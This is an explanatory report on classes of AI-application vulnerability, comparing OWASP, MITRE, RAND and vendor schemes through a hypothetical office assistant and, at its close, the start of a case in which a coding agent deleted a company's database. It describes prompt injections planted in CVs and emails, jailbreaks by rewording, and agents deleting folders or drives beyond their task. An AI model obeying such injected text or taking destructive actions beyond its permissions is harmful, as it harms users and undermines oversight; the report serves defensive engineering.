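# Classes of vulnerability in AI systems: excessive agency, identity and access control, guardrails, content filters and system-prompt exposure

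## How an AI application is put together and what counts as a vulnerability class

An AI application is ordinary software with a language model inside it. The software gathers text, passes it to the model, and displays or acts on whatever the model returns. Weaknesses can occur in the model, in the surrounding software or in the connection between them. Security specialists sort these weaknesses into vulnerability classes, which are groups that share a root cause. Some classes concern power, where an application can do more than its task needs, or identity, where it acts for the wrong person. Others concern the filters and hidden instructions that developers use to try to restrict a model's behavior. Sorting is useful because failures with the same root cause tend to have the same fix, even when they look different.

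An AI product has several components, although people often talk about "the AI" as though it were one. *AI Security Overview*, a guide from the AI Exchange of the security non-profit OWASP, distinguishes the data, models, prompts, retrieval sources, tools and conventional infrastructure, and cautions that conclusions about the model do not automatically hold for the other components.

### One request from start to finish

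A hypothetical AI office assistant reads an employee's mail, searches the company's files and sends messages. It is an agent, meaning a language model run in a loop with tools so that its output causes actions in other systems. A tool is a function that the application lets the model call, here "read mail", "search files" and "send message". Dana, who works in purchasing, asks the assistant to find the latest quote from the paper supplier and send the total to Omar in accounts.

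The application's code checked Dana's password when she signed in. When she presses enter, the application may also run her message through a content filter, which sorts text into allowed and disallowed. The filter usually combines a classifier (a model that gives each text a score) with a threshold score at which the application blocks the text.

The application then assembles the context window, which is all the text the model reads to produce an answer. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and which users do not usually see. It then adds descriptions of the three tools, followed by Dana's message. Everything in the window that Dana cannot see is called hidden context.

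Some of that hidden context comes from a search. OWASP AI Exchange divides this process, called retrieval-augmented generation, into five stages: the application collects documents, cuts them up and indexes them, fetches the pieces that best match a query, inserts those pieces into the prompt, and has the model generate an answer. Someone has to decide which files the application may fetch when it searches on Dana's behalf. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, Microsoft limits the search to data the user could already open. Copilot runs this search, which Microsoft calls grounding, while it prepares the prompt.

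Now the model runs. It may refuse, because its developer trained it to turn down certain requests. Otherwise it returns an answer or a tool call, here a call to read Dana's mail. A tool call is only structured text and has no effect until code runs it. In OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, the model suggests an action and the developer's code carries it out. In Aalto University's *Function Calling and Tool Schemas*, a course text, the application inspects and validates the call before running it. The best place on the route for a firm check is probably just before the call runs, because code can then examine the exact action and its target. The mail server behind the tool can also apply its own permissions.

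The application adds the result of the call to the context window and runs the model again, so the model's input now includes the supplier's email. The model proposes a call to send Omar a message, and the application checks the call and sends the message. Last, the application may check the model's answer before Dana reads it. Copilot's checks at this stage cover security, compliance and privacy.

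Developers use the word "guardrail" for any mechanism meant to keep inputs, outputs or actions within policy. Some guardrails, such as password checks, file permissions and tool-call validation, are ordinary code that returns the same result for the same input every time. Others, such as classifiers and the model's trained refusals, are statistical.

### A rule in a prompt and a rule in code

Suppose the developer wants the assistant never to write to anyone outside the company. One option is a sentence in the system prompt: "Do not send messages to external addresses." The other is a check inside the tool:

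```
def send_message(recipient, body):
    if not recipient.endswith("@ourcompany.example"):
        raise PermissionError("external recipient")
    mail_server.send(recipient, body)
```

The check runs after the model has finished and reads only one field, so the wording of an email in the context window never reaches the `if`, however persuasive it is. The code can still contain mistakes, such as a missing "@" that lets an address at notourcompany.example pass. But a tester can find that mistake, and it stays fixed once the programmer corrects it.

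The sentence in the system prompt works differently. A language model turns the whole context window into a series of tokens (words and fragments of words) and calculates how probable each possible continuation is. The developer's sentence makes an external message less likely, perhaps much less likely, but the supplier's email is in the same series of tokens and also affects the probabilities. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, attributes a family of failures to combining many sources in one context, where the model has no verifiable sign of which text carries authority. Vendors label messages with roles such as "system" and "user" and train models to give some roles priority over others, but that training also works by changing probabilities.

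Prompt injection occurs when text from an untrusted source ends up working as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The article is aimed at engineers who think they have already met this problem in SQL injection, where text typed into a website form reaches a database and runs as a command. Programmers fixed that flaw with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so that the database can never run the text. David C sees no equivalent for language models, because they only predict the next token and have no separate categories for commands and data.

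Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this into a theorem. They ask how well anyone could tell, from a model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from the trusted developer or from an untrusted source. If the two are equally common, the smallest achievable error rate is

$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

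where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap at all). At a TV of 0.98 the best possible method still errs once in a hundred times. Only complete separation brings the error to zero.

The overlap is certain for single tokens, since developers and attackers both write "the" and "should", and a given token gets the same vector whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not derive, some overlap in the deeper layers, where the representation also reflects context. They add that untrusted text feeds into the same calculation that produces refusals and tool calls, and that no finite training set can cover every way of encoding a message. They conclude that nothing inside this shared calculation can guarantee that the model's decisions will depend only on what a text means and not on how it is encoded.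 Even a model with that guarantee could follow a plainly worded command in a supplier's email, because the command is part of what the email means.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't give a failure rate for any particular model. It is consistent with a model that fails once in a million requests and with one that fails daily. Pant and colleagues also exclude cases where a separate program authorises the tool calls, as `send_message` does above.

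Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, count system prompts among the controls that improve behaviour but "remain statistical", and prefer fixed controls wherever a developer can state the rule outside the model. Not every rule allows that. Code can compare an address with a list, but it cannot easily tell whether the body of a message gives away a negotiating position. A prompt or a classifier may be the only option for such judgements, but it is a mistake to use one for a rule that code could enforce. OWASP AI Exchange notes that developers of agents are tempted to leave access control to the model, and advises them to "enforce at infrastructure, not in prompts".

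### Weakness, vulnerability, attack and incident

News coverage uses "weakness", "vulnerability", "attack" and "incident" almost interchangeably. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of weaknesses in software and hardware. Its *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability, and a vulnerability as a flaw, resulting from a weakness, that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. An attack is a deliberate act by an adversary, and an incident is an event that has happened.

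Suppose the office assistant's file-search tool logs in with an administrator's account, because that was the quickest way to get it working. The weakness is that the tool has wider permissions than the person using it. If the company keeps its board minutes in the same file store, the product has a vulnerability, because any employee can get the minutes by asking for them. A trainee who deliberately does so carries out an attack. If the minutes then reach a competitor, the company has an incident.

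It could also have one without any attacker, if the assistant quoted the minutes in reply to an innocent question about parking. Natanzi and Tang's definition of a vulnerability covers this case because it includes weaknesses that someone can trigger by accident. The wider definition seems better for agents, since a model can misread a harmless request and act on the misreading.

The class, in this example, is the weakness seen across many products. Several organizations, including OWASP (2026), publish lists of such classes, but AI vulnerabilities are harder to sort into classes than those in older software. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a list from April 2026, includes a note that it is still difficult to tell common AI attacks from the weaknesses beneath them. For example, people use "prompt injection" to mean both the attack and the flaw that allows it. According to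 the same note, many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities come from weaknesses found in most kinds of software. The administrator's account is one such weakness, because using it would be a mistake even in a search page with no model behind it.

### Identity, permission and the confused deputy

Authentication verifies who someone is, and authorization determines whether that person may have access to a given thing. Dana's password is used for authentication, and the permissions on the file store are used for authorization. A system can get either one right and the other wrong. Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task requires. Xu and colleagues trace this rule to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder.

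How much privilege is too much depends on the assistant's job. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes an assistant much like Dana's that is meant only to summarise mail, but whose mail tool can also send it. The simple remedy there is to replace the tool with one that can only read mail. Dana's assistant is supposed to send messages, so its developer has to limit the sending in some other way, for example by restricting the recipients or having Dana approve each message.

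The limit matters because of the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Suppose the supplier's email contains, below the quote, a hidden request that AI assistants reply with the company's internal price list. The supplier cannot open the company's files, but the assistant can. Authentication succeeds because Dana signed in properly, and authorization succeeds because she may read the price list and send mail. The assistant then sends the list to the supplier, since neither check tests on whose behalf it is acting. Natanzi and Tang want systems to record who authorised each action and which untrusted text influenced it. The cruder test in `send_message` would also have stopped this attack, because the supplier's address is external.

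OWASP AI Exchange names three conditions for a leak of this kind, following the programmer Simon Willison, who called them the lethal trifecta: attacker-controlled text reaches the model, the model has access to sensitive data, and it can send data out. An office assistant that reads outside mail, searches files and sends messages meets all three by design. David C relays a simple remedy from an exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is good, but applied strictly it would block Dana's own request, because the assistant must read the supplier's email and then write to Omar, which the supplier has no right to do.

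### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is input a user gives a model to make it produce something its developer meant it to refuse. People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Willison (2024) defines prompt injection as an attack on applications that combine untrusted text with a developer's trusted prompt, and he doesn't count an attack as prompt injection unless the application combines the two. He defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model itself. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, on maxime.sh, reproduces his definitions.

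Jailbreaks and injections also usually harm different parties. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer's policy, and the typical result is text that the developer did not want the model to write. The supplier's hidden request harms Dana, who has done nothing wrong and may never notice. It needs no forbidden content, because sending a price list is an ordinary office task, so better refusal training does little to protect her. The two overlap, however. Natanzi and Tang treat a jailbreak as one possible goal of an injection, and they note that in an agent with tools a jailbreak can lead to actions as well as words.

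### The office assistant under each class

Each row below describes a separate fault in Dana's assistant. A real product can have several of these faults, and a single attack can exploit more than one.

| Vulnerability class | How the office assistant could suffer it |
|---|---|
| Excessive agency | The mail tool can also delete messages, which no task requires, and the model misreads a request to tidy up and empties a folder. |
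| Identity and access control inside the model | The system prompt reserves salary figures for managers, and an employee gets them by writing that she is a manager. |
| Identity and access control around the model | The sign-in code accepts an email address as proof of identity, so a stranger who enters Dana's address gets Dana's assistant. |
| Guardrail bypass | The model refuses to draft a threatening letter, and a user rewords the request until the refusal fails. |
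| Content-filter gap | The filter examines the text of outgoing messages but not their attachments, and an abusive image goes out. |
| System-prompt exposure | The developer pasted the mail server's password into the system prompt, and the model repeats it to a user who asks about its instructions. |

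## How published lists and vendors' rules classify AI weaknesses

Suppose Dana asks the office assistant to clear out her old drafts, and it deletes the purchasing department's entire shared folder. The assistant only needs to search files, but its file tool can also delete them, and the tool logs in with an administrator's account that can reach files Dana can't. The model misreads her request, with no attacker involved, and neither the tool nor the file store stops the deletion.

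The organizations that classify AI weaknesses would put this failure in different categories, mainly because they sort different things. OWASP ranks risks, while MITRE catalogues the mistakes that lead to vulnerabilities. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examine an AI system part by part. Vendors such as Microsoft sort reports from outsiders, and their rules affect which flaws get an urgent fix.

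### OWASP's ranking of risks

OWASP's Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications has had three editions, dated 2023, 2025 and 2026, and the newest came out in August. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by the security vendor Invicti, lists that edition's entries in order and gives each one's previous rank.

| Entry in the 2026 edition | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
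| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

These entries overlap because they mix causes, attacks and harms. Excessive agency is a cause, prompt injection is usually an attack, and misinformation is a harm. When the supplier's hidden request gets Dana's assistant to send out the price list, the attack is prompt injection, the harm is disclosure of sensitive information, and one cause is the assistant's freedom to send mail without approval. That one event fits each of the top three entries. The overlap matters little when developers use the list as a reminder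 of what to worry about, but it makes incidents harder to count, since an incident may have no single right entry.

OWASP has changed the entries as well as their order. The 2023 edition ranked excessive agency eighth and had separate entries for model denial of service and model theft, titles that are no longer used. 0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, cross-references its own classes to the earlier editions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes unbounded consumption, the entry for applications that don't properly limit use of the model, as a route to disrupted service, ruinous costs or a cloned model. Grouping these harms by their shared cause is probably better than listing them separately, because the same limits on use help against all of them.

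The 2026 edition also has a new ranking method. A vote among practitioners still counts for most of the ranking (three quarters), but OWASP now checks it against 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, which count for the remaining quarter. Of these incidents, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to classify.

The check changed little for some entries. Invicti reports that the vote and the incidents agree fully on sensitive information disclosure and clearly on excessive agency. In OWASP (2026), the project's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity also says that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency. Excessive agency rose three places, from sixth to third. Unbounded consumption rose four, from tenth to sixth, although Invicti calls excessive agency's rise the biggest on the list.

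Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may well be true, but the incident count cannot confirm it, because an overrated risk or poor labelling would also produce a low number.

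Some evidence suggests poor labelling. GCVE, a vulnerability database, linked only 19 records to MITRE's prompt-injection weakness as of October 2026. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat intelligence group found that attackers use prompt injection to reach the code-execution features of agent-building tools such as Flowise and Langflow. An analyst could reasonably record such a flaw as code injection, which would leave the prompt injection that triggered it uncounted.

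The weights alone do not explain how prompt injection stayed on top either. If OWASP had simply averaged the two rankings, first place in the vote and eleventh place in the incidents would come to

$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 11 = 3.5$$

and a lower place in the incidents would make the figure worse. Sensitive information disclosure, if it came second in both, would score 2 and take the lead. OWASP must have combined something finer than places, such as vote totals, or have kept prompt injection first by judgement.

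Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record. Invicti calls this the widest gap on the list. OWASP argues that misinformation is serious because applications can act on wrong answers. Invicti gives the example of a developer's assistant that files a critical ticket for a security hole that doesn't exist, wasting three hours of an engineer's time. By the same reasoning, Dana's lost folder could count as misinformation, since it began with a model's mistake. The incident record moved the entry up only two places, and Invicti thinks it still ranks too low.

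Rankings on the list are also relative. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth, the last place, even as OWASP widened the entry to include, among other things, programs that automatically fetch images or pages mentioned in a model's answer. Such a fetch can send data to an attacker's server. According to Invicti, the entry fell because others became more urgent, not because it became safer. A company whose product displays model output in a browser has no reason to rank it tenth among its own priorities.

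OWASP's design advice matters more than its ranking. OWASP tells developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. The advice applies equally to a supplier's malicious email and to Dana's innocent request.

### A second list for agents, and a third

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications on December 9, 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. The older list covers models used as components inside an application, while the newer one covers models that use tools, retain memory between sessions and affect other systems. OWASP says neither list is complete alone.

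TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) summarises the list's ten entries, ASI01 to ASI10. More than 100 security researchers contributed to the list, and experts from bodies including the US standards agency NIST and the European Commission evaluated it. Excessive agency has no entry of its own. The closest is ASI02, tool misuse and exploitation, in which an agent misuses a legitimate tool because of an ambiguous prompt, too much privilege or poisoned input. Dana's lost folder fits the first two causes. ASI03, identity and privilege abuse, covers agents that reuse, escalate or leak inherited access, and the file tool's use of an administrator's account might belong there.

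Other entries have no counterpart in the older list. ASI07 covers agents that accept messages from one another without checking the sender, ASI08 covers errors that spread from one agent to the next, and ASI09 covers people who trust an agent too much. TechRepublic describes a possible chain in which a hijacked goal leads to a misused tool, then to failures in other agents, and finally to a person approving the result because the agent seems reliable.

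The agent list also introduces "least agency", OWASP's term for giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This principle extends least privilege. Under least privilege, the file tool in Dana's case would lose its administrator's account and could delete only what Dana herself may delete, but that might still include three years of her work. Under least agency, the tool would also have to ask before deleting anything, or lose the ability to delete.

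OWASP has a third list of ten in the document that sets out its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The list ranks risks by severity, as assessed by experts, with tool misuse first, access control violation second and "agent goal and instruction manipulation" last. A very similar risk, "agent goal hijack", is first in OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications. This difference is a good reason not to read much into any entry's position. The scoring document includes a table that maps its ten risks to those in the Agentic Applications list. OWASP acknowledges that some repetition between entries is deliberate because the risks share causes and reinforce each other.

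### MITRE's catalogue of root causes

MITRE's CWE catalogue assigns a number to each type of mistake that leads to vulnerabilities. It has no top ten for AI. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* traces the catalogue to a March 2006 list, in which researchers organized more than 1,500 vulnerabilities in real products into roughly 290 types of mistake. A separate catalogue, CVE, numbers individual flaws in specific products, and another, CAPEC, lists attacks.

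The organizations that assign CVE numbers increasingly add the CWE number too, but they do not always choose well. In Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026), Alec Summers, who leads the CVE and CWE projects at MITRE, says that newcomers often struggle to tell a vulnerability from the underlying weakness. Some choose a weakness based on the outcome when they should look for the condition that caused it. In Dana's case, the outcome is a missing folder, and the conditions that caused it are a tool that could delete folders and an account with too much access.

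In April 2026 MITRE brought its AI-related entries together in view 1448. A view is a way of displaying part of the catalogue, and analysts may not assign its number to a vulnerability. The view holds 17 of the 944 weaknesses that the catalogue then contained, all of which existed already. MITRE classes four of them as specific to AI:

- CWE-1039: an automated recognition system, such as an image classifier, does not properly detect or handle input that someone has altered to fool it.
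- CWE-1426: a product does not properly check a generative model's output against its security, content or privacy policy.
- CWE-1427: a product builds its prompts in such a way that the model fails to distinguish users' input from the developer's directives. MITRE gives "prompt injection" as another name for this.
- CWE-1434: a product runs a model with settings that produce an unacceptable rate of wrong or unexpected output.

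The other 13 are familiar to web programmers. They include command injection, missing authorization and path traversal, in which an attacker uses a manipulated file name to reach files outside the permitted folder. They also include CWE-250, "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", for which MITRE gives "excessive agency" as an alternative name. A product has this weakness if it performs an operation at a higher privilege level than the operation requires.

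The administrator's account fits CWE-250 exactly, but the entry seems too narrow to be a synonym for excessive agency, which OWASP defines to include excessive functions and autonomy as well as excessive permissions. Suppose the developer had connected the file tool through Dana's own account, and the assistant had deleted only Dana's files, without asking her. Deleting files requires permission to delete, so the operation would have run at the minimum privilege level, and an analyst who followed MITRE's wording might find no unnecessary privilege. OWASP would still call it excessive agency because the assistant never needed to delete anything. CWE-1426 may fit this case better, since the product passed the model's proposed deletion to the file store without checking it. MITRE notes in that entry that the impact depends on the access the tools have, such as the ability to write files.

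In its note on the difficulty of separating AI attacks from weaknesses, MITRE also discusses prompt injection. It suggests that the distinction between instructions and data may matter less for its own purposes than it does to AI researchers, who tend to treat the mixing of the two as a deep and unusual problem. CWE describes most weaknesses as insecure behaviour, which can come from design, code, configuration or data. This is sensible for a catalogue, because a product that deletes the wrong folder has the same weakness whatever the cause. It does not help much with repair, because a programmer can correct a line of code but has no equivalent way to correct a tendency that a model learned from data.

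CWE 5.0 followed in October 2026, with 16 new weaknesses. MITRE devoted a separate notice to one of them, CWE-1461, a hardware weakness in which a design behaves differently in simulation and in its synthesised form. For AI, MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) describes a change to the format of entries, which can now record the phase of an AI product's development at which a weakness enters and the phase at which someone can detect or mitigate it. MITRE also added a way to record that two weaknesses overlap, which could help with the classes in this report because they overlap so much. The AI view remains in MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0*, which lists 956 weaknesses in total.

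### Sorting by component

A third approach is to diagram the system and look for what can go wrong in each part. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, covers the system from the training data through the model's internal layers to the interfaces that users see, and identifies 31 classes of vulnerability. Most differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws because they arise from training data and statistical learning rather than coding mistakes. Many can be only partly patched, and for these Alhajjar and colleagues recommend safeguards in the surrounding architecture, checks on where data came from, and continuous monitoring.

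This seems to contradict MITRE, whose AI view consists mostly of ordinary software weaknesses. Google's figures, as Help Net Security reports them, look closer to MITRE's view. Google's researchers counted 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026. Programs that serve models to users had 212 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. Nearly a quarter of those 212 came from interfaces that require no login or from servers that an outsider can trick into fetching an address the outsider chooses. Both faults also occur in software without language models. The few flaws that attackers are known to have exploited include a command injection in LiteLLM, a gateway program that connects applications to models.

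But a vulnerability database is a biased sample. A CVE record suits a flaw that can be located in one version of a product and fixed in the next. A tendency that a model picked up in training has no such location and may persist across versions, as Alhajjar and colleagues point out, so it is less likely to get a CVE number. The databases are therefore probably much more informative about the software around models than about the models themselves. The same bias would affect OWASP's 7,714 incidents, which came from public databases of this kind.

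The two approaches also lead to different priorities. Alhajjar and colleagues judge that vulnerabilities in training data present the greatest overall risk, since poisoned data can embed a lasting weakness that spreads to every deployment. In OWASP's 2026 list, data and model poisoning fell from fourth place to fifth. These rankings are compatible because the first assesses how far the damage could spread, while OWASP's mostly records what practitioners worry about at work. A company that trains its own models should probably give more weight to the first. A company like Dana's, which buys a model and connects it to its files, has much more control over the connection than over the training data.

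Academic surveys from 2026 also classify vulnerabilities by component. The survey by Natanzi and Tang sorts them by stage in a model's life and by layer of the application. OWASP's scoring document uses a similar scheme called MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, from the foundation model and its data to the wider ecosystem of agents.

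Sorting by component is useful for assigning repairs, because different teams usually look after the model, the tools and the file store. It works less well for failures that involve several components. In Dana's case, the model misread the request, the tool offered a function nobody needed, and the account had access to the whole file store. Fixing any one of these would have saved at least part of the folder. An analyst who has to name a single component will probably choose the one that is easiest to fix, which here is the tool or its account. That may be a good choice, but it isn't based on the diagram.

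### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

Lists such as OWASP's have little direct effect on a person who finds a flaw. The vendor's rules determine whether the report counts as a security matter, how quickly someone reviews it and, in a bounty programme, how much it pays. Jailbreaks are the hardest to classify, because a successful one breaks the developer's policy but may not breach the product's security.

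Microsoft bases the severity of a prompt injection on what the attacker can do to another user, regardless of the injection's wording or cleverness. It rates an injection as "critical" if the attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click on something first, the rating drops one level to "important".

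Microsoft assesses harmful content separately. Its rules name 11 categories, among them hate speech, self-harm, election integrity and help with chemical or nuclear weapons. Microsoft decides only whether a report is in or out of scope for investigation and assigns no severity. It considers how detailed the model's answer was and whether the information was available elsewhere. A jailbreak that produces a hateful essay would therefore go through this separate process. Microsoft still invites such reports, except for child sexual abuse material, for which it has other channels.

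0DIN uses the term "prompt injection" much more broadly than Willison, who keeps jailbreaks separate. Its "prompt injection" class includes instructions that a researcher puts into an ordinary user prompt to override a model's safety mechanisms, and 0DIN cross-references the class to jailbreaking in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Severity in this class ranges from low to high.

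| What a researcher reports | Microsoft | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|
| An injection that takes another user's data | Critical or important | Low to high |
| A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text | Content issue, no severity | Low to high, as prompt injection |
| The text of a system prompt | Not a vulnerability | Low |
| A working copy of a confidential model | Critical | Severe |

The two agree about stolen models and differ most about text. This may be partly because Microsoft has to protect millions of users from one another, so it needs to know whose data is at risk, whereas a programme that studies models can treat any repeatable way around a model's training as a finding in itself.

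0DIN's example of prompt injection shows how a broad class can obscure the underlying fault. A researcher poses as an administrator, and a customer-support chatbot gives him another customer's billing details. 0DIN describes a chatbot trained on private billing data, so access to that data depends on how the model responds to a claim of being an administrator. The fault is in the surrounding system, which neither verified the researcher's identity nor limited the data the model could reach. A developer who classifies the case as prompt injection may try to detect manipulative messages, whereas one who classifies it as an access-control failure will keep billing data out of the training and have ordinary code fetch only the signed-in customer's records. A manipulative message then can't expose another customer's billing details.

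The case against calling a jailbreak a vulnerability rests on definitions like MITRE's, which require harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. A user who gets a model to write a forbidden essay has not read anyone else's files or broken a service. The text may be offensive or dangerous, but any harm it causes happens outside the system. A practical objection is that security teams prioritise by severity, and it is hard to score an essay whose danger depends on whether a search engine would have supplied the same information.

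The argument for calling a jailbreak a security flaw is that it defeats a refusal, which is a control the developer built on purpose. Getting past a password prompt is a security flaw regardless of what the user then reads. The comparison is imperfect because a password protects something that belongs to somebody, whereas a refusal often protects the public from the user, but it is much stronger when the forbidden output is a tool call. A jailbreak that works once may also work for thousands of people, and the developer cannot respond to methods it never hears about.

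In MITRE's catalogue, CWE-1426 covers a failure to check output against a *content* policy as well as a security policy, so a product that lets a forbidden essay through can have a recognised weakness even if there is no vulnerability to report. CWE-1427, the prompt-injection entry, fits such a case less well. CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Details* reproduces a comment to analysts that jailbreaking may have a different root cause, as may injection through third-party sources that the product should not have trusted.

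Vulnerability numbering is consistent with this split. The CVE Program has had guidance on AI-related vulnerabilities since February 2025, and MITRE's AI view cites it. The most recent of the 19 records that GCVE linked to CWE-1427, from October 2026, concerns GitLab, a platform on which programmers store and manage code. A user with an account could insert text into an AI agent's instructions and potentially cause it to run unintended commands. That flaw has affected versions, a fix and a consequence for someone other than the person typing, all of which are usually absent when a user gets a model to write a forbidden essay.

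The most workable test is probably Microsoft's, which classifies a weakness by what it lets an attacker do to someone else. Under this test, a jailbreak that only produces text for the person who asked is a content failure, but the same jailbreak may be a vulnerability in an agent that can send mail or delete records. However, Microsoft's rules give no severity rating to content such as real help with a weapon, which can do more harm than most data breaches. A separate severity scale for content would fill this gap, but so far Microsoft only classifies content as in scope or out of scope.

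### Scoring severity with AIVSS

For ordinary software, security teams commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a base score from 0 to 10. OWASP's AIVSS adjusts that score for agents, on the premise that the same flaw does more damage in a program that can plan, use tools and act without supervision. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to March 2026.

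The calculation has four inputs, and the security vendor Spektion works through an example. The flaw has a CVSS base score *B* of 6.0. An assessor then rates the agent on ten amplifying factors, and the ratings add up to 7.0 out of 10, which gives a fraction *F* of 0.70. The threat multiplier *T* is 0.97, because someone has shown a working proof of concept. The mitigation factor *M* is 0.83, for partial protection. The formula is

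$$\text{AIVSS} = \bigl(B + (10 - B) \times F \times T\bigr) \times M$$

The gap between 6.0 and the maximum of 10 is 4.0. Multiplying it by 0.70 and 0.97 gives an uplift of 2.716, which raises the score to 8.716. The mitigation factor then lowers it to 7.2, which AIVSS classes as high.

Since the uplift is a share of the remaining distance to 10, the score cannot pass 10 as long as none of the multipliers exceeds 1. The same design also narrows the gap between minor and serious flaws. With the other three inputs unchanged, a trivial flaw with a base score of 2.0 would end up at 6.2, and a serious one with a base score of 9.0 would drop to 8.0, reducing a seven-point difference to less than two. In a highly autonomous agent, the score therefore depends more on the agent than on the flaw. This fits the premise and is useful for comparing one agent with another. It is less useful to a team deciding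 which of forty flaws in a single agent to fix first, because the scores will be close together.

The arithmetic also has a statistical weakness, and OWASP's document includes a caveat about it. CVSS scores rank flaws, but the step from 2 to 3 may not represent the same increase in danger as the step from 8 to 9. The formula adds and multiplies the scores as though the steps were equal, so the final figure is best treated as a rough band.

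Dana's case shows another limit. In Spektion's example, the base score measures the technical severity of a flaw with a CVE number, but no such flaw caused the deletion. Someone would first have to score the over-permissioned connection as if it were a bug, and two assessors could easily give it different scores before they considered the ten factors.

### Where each classification puts the deleted folder

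| Classification | Place for the deleted folder |
|---|---|
| OWASP, Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2026 | Excessive agency, in third place |
| OWASP, Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02), perhaps with identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) |
| OWASP, core risks in AIVSS | Agentic AI tool misuse, in first place |
| MITRE, view 1448 | CWE-250 for the administrator's account; CWE-1426 for the unchecked deletion |
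| Component-based taxonomies | The tool and its account, or the model if the analyst blames the misreading |
| Microsoft, AI severity rules | No listed category, because nobody attacked another user |
| 0DIN | Closest to "interpreter jailbreak", of medium severity, which assumes that someone manipulates the model |

AIVSS has the closest match. In one of its scenarios, a misinterpreted instruction or a prompt injection leads an agent with high privileges to treat "clear cache" as an order to delete the root directory, which holds everything on the machine. OWASP distinguishes this from malicious code execution, because the commands are valid and the agent has permission to run them. Its references include a December 2025 report in *The Register* that Google's coding platform had deleted a user's entire drive.

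Microsoft's and 0DIN's rules fit the case badly because they are written for problems that involve an attacker. Microsoft reserves the right to classify unlisted problems as it sees fit, so it might still consider a report about Dana's folder. But she might have to present it as an ordinary product fault, and it could then wait in a different queue from a security flaw with the same cause. If the supplier's email had triggered the deletion of the same files, through the same tool and account, without any action from Dana, the problem would be critical under Microsoft's table because the attacker would have used the assistant to perform a privileged action on her behalf.

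The choice of class also affects the repair. An engineer who reads CWE-250 will replace the administrator's account with one that has fewer permissions. OWASP's advice on excessive agency, as Infosecurity Magazine summarises it, is to reduce the number of tools, their functions and their permissions, so the engineer would also remove the delete function. Under tool misuse, OWASP's scoring document highlights missing runtime controls, such as a pause for human confirmation before a risky action and a way to shut the agent down that does not depend on its cooperation. For an assistant that only searches files, removing the delete function is the easiest of these repairs and the least likely to go wrong. An assistant whose job includes deleting files would need reduced permissions and runtime controls instead.

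## Excessive agency: the deletion of PocketOS's database

In April 2026 a small software company called PocketOS lost its customer database in much the same way as Dana loses her folder. An AI agent that was trying to fix a minor problem had access to far more than its task required, and it deleted data the company depended on. No attacker was involved. Excessive agency ranks third in OWASP's 2026 list, and this example is well documented because the company's founder and its hosting provider both published accounts.

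### How the agent deleted the database

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mainly car rental firms, use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its database on a volume, or virtual disk, at the cloud host Railway. Customers used the production environment, and the company tested changes in a separate staging environment. The company used Cursor for programming, a code editor whose built-in agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

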